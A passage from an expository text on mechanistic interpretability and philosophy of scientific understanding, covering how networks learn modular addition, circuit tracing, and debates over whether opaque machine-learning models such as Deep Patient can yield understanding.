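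People do this kind of addition when they add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. The network does something similar on a clock face with 113 hours. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and outputs the answer whose angle matches the total.

If p is the number of hours on the face, the network gives the number a the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes, namely k/p of a full turn. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and it adds angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

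cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of terms with different frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Each term has the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A face with seven hours is small enough to work through. Let a be 5 and b be 4, so that the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the term for c = 2 is cos(2π · 7/7), which is 1 because the angle is a full turn. The terms for the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, are cos(2π · 8/7) and cos(2π · 6/7), both about 0.62. These are the scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added:

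| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough in principle, because only the right answer scores 1. But on a face with 113 hours, the runner-up would score 0.998, and a tiny error in the network's arithmetic could push its score above the right answer's. A second frequency helps because it gives high scores to different wrong answers. In the table, it widens the gap between the right answer and the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

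Someone who understands this algorithm can predict how changes to the network would affect its answers. If an engineer gave the number 5 the angle that belongs to 6, every sum involving 5 would be one too high. If she removed the k = 1 term from the small example, the highest-scoring answers after 2 would become 5 and 6.

### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues checked their account of the network in several ways. They first fitted a weighted sum of the five cosine terms to the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. This sum explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

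They then removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, whereas removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The account predicts that the network uses the five frequencies to compute its answers, and apparently most of the rest added error.

Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed simple trigonometric formulas, each with a single frequency. When they replaced those units' outputs with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. They identified ten combinations of the units' outputs, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The network did better than before when it used only those ten combinations. Removing them raised its loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would have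 got by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The account also explained why this network, like Freeborn's, got its training pairs right long before new ones. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did on the training pairs at different points in training with the five frequencies removed. From about 1,400 passes onwards it did steadily worse without them, so it was coming to depend on them well before it improved on new pairs. That improvement came as a penalty on large weights removed the answers it had memorised.

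*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the network's frequencies to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights happen to favour some frequencies over others.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add on a clock face with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. It used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other gave all its inputs equal weight, so it could not use attention to multiply cosines and sines. It used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

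Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The halfway points for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. On the seven-hour face, for example, 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 1 + 1 all give 2, but the halfway point for 1 + 1 is on the opposite side of the centre from the other two. The network therefore has to give the same answer for both ends of a line, which it can do with absolute values. These are easy to build from relu units, as in the absolute-value network.

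The Pizza has a weakness. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their halfway point is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and it is hard to tell which line it is on. The formula for the scores contains an extra factor that becomes small for such pairs:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) × |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 6 + 3 scores 0.22. Both would score 1 with the Clock.

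Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell the two methods apart. When they removed all but one circle from each network, the second network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The first network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock.

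Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partly switched on. As they increased its strength, the networks changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and some appeared to combine the two. Many used neither algorithm. Only about 34 per cent of one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 after division by 7, and several leave 10 after division by 13, but only 10 does both. In McCracken and colleagues' account, each frequency similarly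 narrows the answer to a group of candidates. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups. This also explains why a network needs so few frequencies, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of p.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza still matters for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing most of its circles, though not for explaining why five frequencies are enough for 113 hours.

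### What an explanation has to predict

An explanation of this kind names an algorithm and specifies where in the network each step takes place. Researchers can test both claims at once by swapping values between runs. Suppose they believe that a certain group of units in the seven-hour network represents b. They run the network on 5 + 4, but halfway through they replace that group's values with those from a run on 5 + 6. If they are right, the network should now answer 4, because 11 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. They can repeat this with many pairs and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

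This test is stricter than checking that the algorithm and the network give the same answers. Ordinary addition with remainders gives the same answer as the network on almost every pair of numbers, but it doesn't involve circles, so we can't use it to predict what removing a frequency will do. A similar test applies to people who claim to understand a model.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

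*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how good an explanation of a network is by how much it shortens a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure.

One study used a small transformer that takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network.

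Gross and colleagues also worked out how the network finds the largest number. It gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If the inputs are 12, 20, 3 and 21, for example, the 21 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the network returns 21.

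With part of this account, they could skip most of the inputs. The attention layer takes a weighted average of what it reads, so if no smaller number can mislead the network by itself, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Using more of the account made the proofs shorter again. The lengths below are the approximate numbers of arithmetical operations, and the accuracies are averages over 151 networks trained from different starting weights:

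| What the proof uses | Length | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input tested | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one step that the explanation justifies | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses an understanding of the network, namely that certain quantities inside it hardly vary. Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

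Proof length alone would be a bad measure, since the shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least zero. An explanation is better if it gives a tighter bound for the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for explanations of networks, values this method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. But the method doesn't test whether a person understands the explanation. A student could run a two-million-step proof on her computer without knowing why any step is valid.

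The method is also very demanding, because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network contains 10,000 small errors, each of which can raise or lower a score by 0.01. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel and change the score by about 1. But someone who cannot prove that they cancel has to allow for a change of 100, which may be far larger than the score itself. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their small transformer, where some worst-case errors were orders of magnitude larger than the actual ones. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, a proof may be long because the network contains noise, even if people understand the rest of the network well.

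### Tracing circuits in language models

People understood addition and how to find the largest number before any network learned to do them, but language models do many things for which researchers have no known formula to look for. Researchers therefore start by finding parts with recognisable meanings, such as GraphCast's cyclone feature, and then work out how those parts affect one another. They use the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that performs a task.

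In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues applied this approach to language models in commercial use. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with more readable substitutes and draws a graph of which features contributed to which in producing a particular response. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say the method has found circuits for a variety of behaviours but does not fully explain what the model attends to. The connections between features are also noisy when averaged over many prompts, so researchers get a clean graph only for one prompt at a time. Each graph therefore explains a single response, not a general rule like the one Nanda and colleagues found. A circuit may also partly reflect the substitutes rather than the original model.

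Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks that need no substitutes. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network had to choose between two ways of continuing a program, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary networks of similar ability.

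One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has nine connections. One unit detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. When the quotation has to end, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. Gao and colleagues confirmed that such circuits are enough for their tasks by fixing everything else in the network at its average value. When they removed only the circuits, the networks did very badly.

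Another circuit closes lists in Python, which begin and end with square brackets. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The network checks whether the share of symbols so far that are opening brackets is above a threshold, rather than counting the brackets. For illustration, suppose the threshold is 0.15. If two of ten symbols are opening brackets, the share is 0.2, and the network correctly closes both. If two of 20 are, the share is only 0.1, and it closes just one.

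Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the network did fail on long lists. They also predicted that an extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list would make the network close the list twice, which it did. People who had only seen the network's answers to short, tidy programs would have had no reason to expect either failure.

### How much of a model this explains

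The account of the addition network covers nearly everything it does. In the Python networks, Gao and colleagues found circuits for all 20 tasks but worked out only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, and the account of the third, which involves remembering what type of value a variable has, is only partial. The tasks are a tiny part of what the Python networks can do, and those networks are far smaller than current language models.

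Sparse networks are hard to scale up because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse network's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. But a single weight may do different jobs in different circuits, so a list of these explanations would not yet explain the whole network.

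Sparse networks would be more useful if ordinary ones worked the same way, and some evidence suggests they do. The trick with long lists also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their internal values. When they changed the sparse network's value for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in the only other task they report.

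### When several explanations fit

Most of these studies look for the algorithm inside a network, which assumes there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to check a vast number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and learned the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two-valve pump from an earlier section fails by the same rule.

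Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logical test, such as "at least one valve is open", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that could be carrying out the steps. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways, and all of them passed the swapping test perfectly.

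An even smaller network shows how this can happen. If x and y are 1 for an open valve and 0 for a closed one, this network computes XOR:

output = relu(x + y) − 2 · relu(x + y − 1)

The network's first unit outputs 0, 1 or 2, which is consistent with two interpretations. A researcher who counts every value above 0.5 as "yes" will conclude that the unit tests whether at least one valve is open, while one who sets the cutoff at 1.5 will conclude that it tests whether both are.

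A better explanation than either is that the first unit counts the open valves. Méloux and colleagues considered only explanations made of yes-or-no tests, which may account for some of the ambiguity they found, though allowing other kinds would not remove the 85 circuits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, even with the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has little to fit. An account of Nanda and colleagues' network has to fit more than a million scores. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that harder tasks reduce the ambiguity, because networks that learned several logical functions at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. However, larger networks allowed more. When the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

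Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. People who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network predicted the same result for every possible change to it, someone who had learned either could answer any question about how the network would behave.

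But researchers test only some of the possible changes, and two explanations that predict the same results for those changes may predict different results for others. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, since several can be about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which would require researchers to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. An easier precaution is to look for a case in which the rival explanations make different predictions, as Zhong and colleagues did.

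### Pictures that survive randomisation

Explanations can also look convincing while depending little on the network. A saliency map is an image that marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. If a network classifies a photograph as a bird, the map may highlight the bird's outline, and people will naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map barely changed, although the network had lost what it had learned. Such a map cannot show how the trained network recognises birds, because a network that cannot recognise them produces almost the same map. A program that only traced the outlines in a photograph would also produce a convincing picture.

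Other saliency maps did change, so the result does not count against every kind. It also does not count against the account of the addition network, because that network fails when researchers remove its frequencies from the scores. A map that passes the check depends on the weights in some way, but it is not necessarily right. Researchers still have to find out whether the highlighted pixels affected the answer as the map suggests.

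### Rules for drawing conclusions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding what a result about a network's insides establishes. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, where researchers have made similar mistakes in studying brains. The paper starts from the premise that every result depends on the method of measurement, and uses saliency maps as one example. Removing parts of a network has the same problem, because a part's apparent importance can vary with what researchers put in its place.

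The first of their five principles is to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. Researchers who study single units tend to explain a network by its single units, even if the computation depends on large groups of them. The second is to check that the network uses the information probes find in it.

Hu and colleagues then distinguish whether a part matters from what it does. Zebra finches stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, which makes the silenced region seem more important than it is. In language models, later parts can make up for the loss of an attention head, so removing the head may have little effect even if it normally does important work.

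By this standard, some of the evidence for the Clock was weaker than it looked. Removing a circle can also lower a Pizza network's accuracy, so the drop shows that a network uses circles but not whether it adds angles or finds halfway points. Zhong and colleagues could tell the two methods apart because they fail on different sums.

We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another, which is the subject of the fourth principle. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. They concluded that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which they could not have learned by silencing only one side.

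The last principle is to look for what stays the same across networks, and then to reconsider the original choice of parts. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm of a circuit in language models stayed fairly stable across training and model sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that produced GraphCast's features, show a similar pattern. If researchers train one twice from different starting weights, individual features may differ, but the features together can cover the same range of internal values. A researcher who interpreted each feature in the first autoencoder could find some of them missing from the second.

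Following these principles does not guarantee a single explanation, and Hu and colleagues do not test whether it leads researchers to better explanations. But it would have stopped anyone from concluding that all networks add like clocks because one did.

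## From understanding a model to understanding the world

A complete account of the algorithm inside a network describes only the network. Suppose the shipyard's engineers worked out every step their network takes to estimate a hull's resistance. To understand why water resists real hulls, they would also need evidence that something in the water corresponds to those steps. Models that anyone can follow need the same kind of evidence, and the need is easier to see in a model like that.

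### Schelling's checkerboard

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how neighbourhoods become racially segregated. He designed it using two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, where each coin stands for a household and each empty square for a vacant house. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes a version in which a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The moves continue until no coin meets this condition.

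A coin in the middle of the board has up to eight neighbours. With three of its own kind (37.5 per cent) it stays, and with two (25 per cent) it moves, so it will put up with being outnumbered by five to three. If someone scatters equal numbers of the two kinds at random, the chance that a coin with eight neighbours has two or fewer of its own kind is

(1 + 8 + 28) / 256 ≈ 14%

So only about one such coin in seven has to move at first. But one move often causes another. If a coin with three like neighbours out of eight loses one of them, it has two out of seven, or 29 per cent, and has to move as well. Arrivals can also cause moves. A coin with two like neighbours out of six stays put, but if a coin of the other kind settles next to it, it too has only two out of seven and has to move. The board ends up in large blocks of one kind, where most coins have far more like neighbours than they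 need to stay put.

The rule for moving the coins did not require this outcome. If the two kinds had alternated from the start, like the colours of the board, four of the eight neighbours of each coin away from the edges would have been of its own kind, and no coin would have moved.

Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could produce segregation, without institutional racism. His model shows that they could, so it is a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would identify what caused segregation in a particular city, such as Chicago, which the model cannot show.

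A how-possibly explanation can still change people's minds. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) draws on the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who holds that models like Schelling's can be used to test beliefs of the form "Y cannot happen without X". Many people believed that segregation had to result from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination. Schelling's checkerboard model gave them a reason to doubt this, although he did not try to show that it resembled a real city.

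It could do so only because the story is credible. The economist Robert Sugden compares such models to realistic novels, whose characters never existed but behave as people might. If the coins had clustered because they were magnetic, the board would have looked the same, but nobody would have learned anything about cities. Judging whether the story is credible takes some knowledge of how people choose houses, so even a how-possibly explanation depends partly on knowledge from outside the model.

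### From possible causes to actual ones

A real city can look like Schelling's final board for different reasons. Suppose landlords in the north rent only to one group, and landlords in the south only to another. A map of the city would show two solid blocks even if every resident preferred a mixed street. A match between the board and the map is therefore weak evidence that preferences caused the segregation.

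To get better evidence, researchers would have to find out whether residents have such preferences and act on them when they move. They would also have to check whether something else, such as banks refusing loans, would have separated the groups anyway. Sullivan reports that William Clark tested the model in the early 1990s, about twenty years after Schelling published it, and found limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause.

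Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty." Clark's results reduced it without changing the model. A student who had mastered the checkerboard in 1971 understood it just as well in 1991, but by then she could use it to understand a little more about cities. The model was still needed, because a survey can show that people have mild preferences, but it takes something like the checkerboard to show why these can produce such sharp boundaries.

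Scientists do not always have to collect this evidence from scratch. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish toy models that are embedded in an established theory from autonomous ones, which are not. They argue that autonomous toy models sometimes provide only how-possibly understanding, while embedded ones provide how-actually understanding if certain conditions hold. Newton's model of two orbiting bodies is embedded in his mechanics, so an astronomer who applies it to the Moon can rely on centuries of tests of the law of gravitation and only has to check that no other force matters much. Schelling's model is autonomous, because he had no comparable theory of why people move house.

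De Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon combines several of these requirements. De Regt and colleagues now propose that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that involves an intelligible representation of the phenomenon, fits the observations (empirical adequacy) and does not contradict itself. The original 2017 version required an intelligible theory rather than an intelligible representation.

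Schelling's model is intelligible and consistent, but whether it is empirically adequate depends on which observations count. In the city with the biased landlords, it fits the map but not the records of who moved and why. The criterion therefore gives the right result there only if "empirical adequacy" covers evidence about causes as well as the overall pattern. De Regt and colleagues treat adequacy and consistency as values that scientists may rank and apply differently in different contexts, so they leave scientists to decide which evidence counts. The same evidence about causes is needed to judge whether the model explains the city at all, so failing the model for not explaining it would not avoid that decision.

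### Which parts of a model have to be true

Schelling's model would contain falsehoods even if strong evidence supported it. Households do not live on a grid, and they do not always take the nearest vacant house. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand the world through a model that is partly false.

Catherine Elgin thinks they can. In her view, a representation need only be "true enough". In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) take her to mean that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger argument, explanation or theory it belongs to.

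Kareem Khalifa is stricter. He holds that a person understands why something happened to the extent that her grasp of the explanation approaches scientific knowledge of it, so she has to get close to a correct explanation. He can allow that a false model helps her do this.

According to Michael Strevens, a falsehood can be harmless because an idealisation in a good explanation marks something that makes no difference to the result. When the stunt planner assumes a vacuum, he in effect claims that air does not affect whether the car gets across. At the speed he calculated, air resistance would shorten a typical car's eight-metre jump by about a centimetre, so the claim is true unless he leaves almost no margin. Strevens holds that the parts of the explanation that do make a difference have to be true.

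All three could probably accept Schelling's grid, provided that the coins would also cluster on an irregular street plan. None of them should accept a false assumption about why people move if the aim is to explain an actual city. They differ more over falsehoods that modellers cannot remove. Batterman and Rice think some models would not work without their distortions. If they are right, nobody could separate the true part of such a model from the false part and credit the true part with the understanding.

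Strevens has a good answer in some of these cases. Biologists assume an infinite population to rule out random changes in how common a gene variant is. In a population of a million, if a variant has a frequency of 50%, chance typically changes that by only about 0.04 percentage points per generation. No population is infinite, but the assumption stands for the true claim that chance hardly matters in large populations. It is less clear that every indispensable falsehood can be translated this way. Either way, scientists who use a false model still need evidence about which of its falsehoods matter for their target.

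### Sullivan's argument about networks

A scientist who uses the checkerboard to study cities understands the checkerboard first. Many philosophers assume that this order is necessary, and that people can therefore learn little about the world from a network they don't understand. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, not opacity, mainly limits how much people can learn.

She begins with factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and a program can compute it in at least two ways:

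recursive: 4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × (3 × 2!) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) = 24

iterative: 1, then 1 × 2 = 2, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24

The recursive program starts multiplying only after it has worked down to 1, while the iterative one keeps a running product. If a climate model uses factorials, a climate scientist does not need to know which method computes them. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box. Similarly, users of Schelling's model can learn from it without knowing the order in which the coins moved, or even whether a computer moved them.

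Sullivan accepts that if people knew only that mixed boards went into Schelling's model and segregated boards came out, they could not use it to explain anything. But she thinks people know more than this about neural networks. Modellers choose the architecture and the training method, and they can partly check which inputs matter, for example with saliency maps. In her view, this is enough for people to understand a phenomenon with a network, as long as they have evidence linking the network to the phenomenon.

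To support this, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built one of them, Deep Patient, from the medical records of over 700,000 people. They tested it on 76,214 patients, using records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 2014, and reported a 15 per cent improvement in accuracy. It did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said of such networks, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

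Deep Patient did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, how often a patient had been tested was little help in predicting it. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. When a doctor orders a test because she suspects a disease, her decision can help to predict the diagnosis, but it has nothing to do with why the patient became ill. The link between the network and the development of disease is therefore quite uncertain.

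Another network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer, and its developers claimed it did better than dermatologists. The link is much stronger here, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer and use it to decide which moles to biopsy. Sullivan thinks this network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The developers trained it mostly on images of white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients. Sullivan treats this as a limit on the network's scope.

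The last network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory that orientation depends on exposure to hormones before birth. But they also noted that the network used cues such as grooming and how people pose, which that theory does not explain, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that this network, however accurate, provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

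In her view, the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so she attributes the difference to the link. This is good evidence that the link matters, but because opacity is the same in all three cases, the comparison can't show whether opacity matters too.

### A factorial and a digit classifier

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree with Sullivan that the link matters, but they think opacity also limits understanding. They first object to the comparison with factorials. Someone who does not know how a program computes factorials still knows what it computes, because a one-line rule gives the right answer for every whole number.

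Nobody has such a rule for handwritten digits. Even if every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images of 28 by 28 pixels is

2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶

and the standard collection for training and testing digit classifiers has labels for 70,000 of them. People therefore know the correct classification only through samples. They could write out the function that a trained network computes, but it would be far too complicated to reason with. All they usually know is that it mostly agrees with the correct labels on the images they have tried.

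Sullivan could reply that most of those images are meaningless speckle, and that people know what a 7 is about as well as they know what a factorial is. This reply is somewhat persuasive for digits, since a person can look at a clear image and say which digit it shows. But nobody can tell from a medical record whether the patient will develop schizophrenia, so the reply does not work for Deep Patient.

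The comparison with Schelling's model has a similar weakness. Its users don't know the order of the moves, but they know the rule that causes them, because Schelling chose it. They can state it in a sentence about people who leave when they are heavily outnumbered. Users of a trained network don't know the rule.

Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan says Deep Patient explains how one model can predict many diseases from medical records, but they point out that this is a fact about prediction. Schelling's model identifies a possible cause of segregation, whereas Deep Patient's success does not by itself identify a possible cause of diabetes.

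Who is right depends partly on the kind of understanding. Objectual understanding can come from grasping mere correlations, so a dermatologist who learns from a network that a certain pattern of colour often goes with melanoma gains a little of it. For this kind of understanding, Sullivan's claim is plausible but fairly modest. Explanatory understanding of why a mole became cancerous requires grasping something close to the actual causes, and Räz and Beisbart think her claim is false for this kind. A network may succeed by using features that merely accompany the causes, and people who do not know which features it uses cannot rule this out.

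An obvious objection is that this is just link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that opacity and link uncertainty cannot be neatly separated, because learning which features a network uses reduces its opacity and also helps people check the link. The pneumonia models support this view, since doctors needed both a readable model and their own knowledge of hospitals to find the mistake about asthma.

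### What users have to know about a network

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan clarifies her view in a reply to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. She says that people must know an algorithm's goal but may not need to know how the algorithm achieves it. For example, a program that draws a map of New York's subway has to get the connections between stations right, and its users have to know that this is its purpose, but they don't need to know how it calculates the connections.

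Which details matter depends on what people want to understand. A traveller can ignore what language the map program is written in, but an engineer studying why such programs crash needs to know it. Sullivan therefore rejects any list of features that are irrelevant for every purpose.

She applies this to the pneumonia network, which accurately predicted deaths under existing treatment but would have misled anyone who used it to plan treatment. So the same network can be securely linked to one target and still mislead about another.

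Tamir and Shech suggested that machine learning helps people understand only the relationships among features in the data, and that they should not expect causal explanations from it. Sullivan replies that scientists use those relationships to develop hypotheses about causes, which other research can then support. If the dermatologist's pattern of colour leads her to a previously unknown process in skin cells, and she confirms it in the laboratory, she understands melanoma better even if she never finds out how the network works.

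This is a convincing defence of using opaque networks in research, but it gives the network a smaller part. The dermatologist's explanation comes from the laboratory, and the network only pointed her towards it. Sullivan also does not say in general how much people need to know about how a network works. She thinks they usually know enough in practice, and that the remaining work is mostly checking the network against other models and evidence.

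### The thunderstorm that a network predicted

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart examines what is missing when a scientist has only a correct prediction. She might train a network on weather records, without using any theory of the weather, and correctly predict a thunderstorm. According to Beisbart, she understands why the storm happened only if she has a broadly correct explanation, accepts it for good reasons and can use it, for example to work out what would have happened if the air had been drier. He requires acceptance rather than belief because de Regt, among others, thinks that scientists can understand with models they do not believe.

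What the network does can be written as an argument:

1. This morning the temperature, pressure and humidity had certain values.
2. The afternoon's weather depends on those values in the way that the network's function specifies.
3. So there will be a thunderstorm this afternoon.

The scientist may have good reason to believe the second step if the network has been right many times before. But as stated, the step includes no law, cause or mechanism. A physics-based forecast can also be written as an argument, but its premises include known laws. The network's function may contain the same laws, but the scientist cannot tell whether it does. Beisbart compares her to someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is without knowing the address himself.

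She could answer some what-if questions by running the network with drier air. Beisbart replies that the ability to answer them would belong to her and the computer together, and that she still would not have an explanation. After many runs she might learn to anticipate the results without the computer, which he counts as some degree of objectual understanding.

Researchers sometimes know that a network contains an explanation. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, which Vafa and colleagues could not do with their transformer. But Lemos and colleagues had designed their network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws, a case of what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

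He is more positive about research that compares several runs of a model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly changes in the Earth's temperature and on the factors that alter how much energy the atmosphere gains or loses. It reproduced the observed warming when they included the human contribution to those factors, but not when they left it out. If the model correctly represents the connection between those factors and temperature, this is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming.

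The method works only if the input being changed is not a proxy for some other cause. For example, if a network forecasts storms from a barometer, changing the reading can change the forecast but not the weather. So researchers have to know a good deal about the causes in advance. But they don't need to know what happens inside the model, as Beisbart says, and this gives some support to Sullivan's view.

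The barometer example also shows that the idea of link uncertainty needs refining. A meteorologist can be almost certain that falling pressure and storms go together, and in that sense the link between a barometer-reading network and the weather is well supported, but she still cannot use the network to explain a storm. To explain something with a model, scientists need evidence that the model captures causes, or whatever else their explanation relies on, and a well-tested correlation may not provide that evidence.

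### Accuracy as evidence for the link

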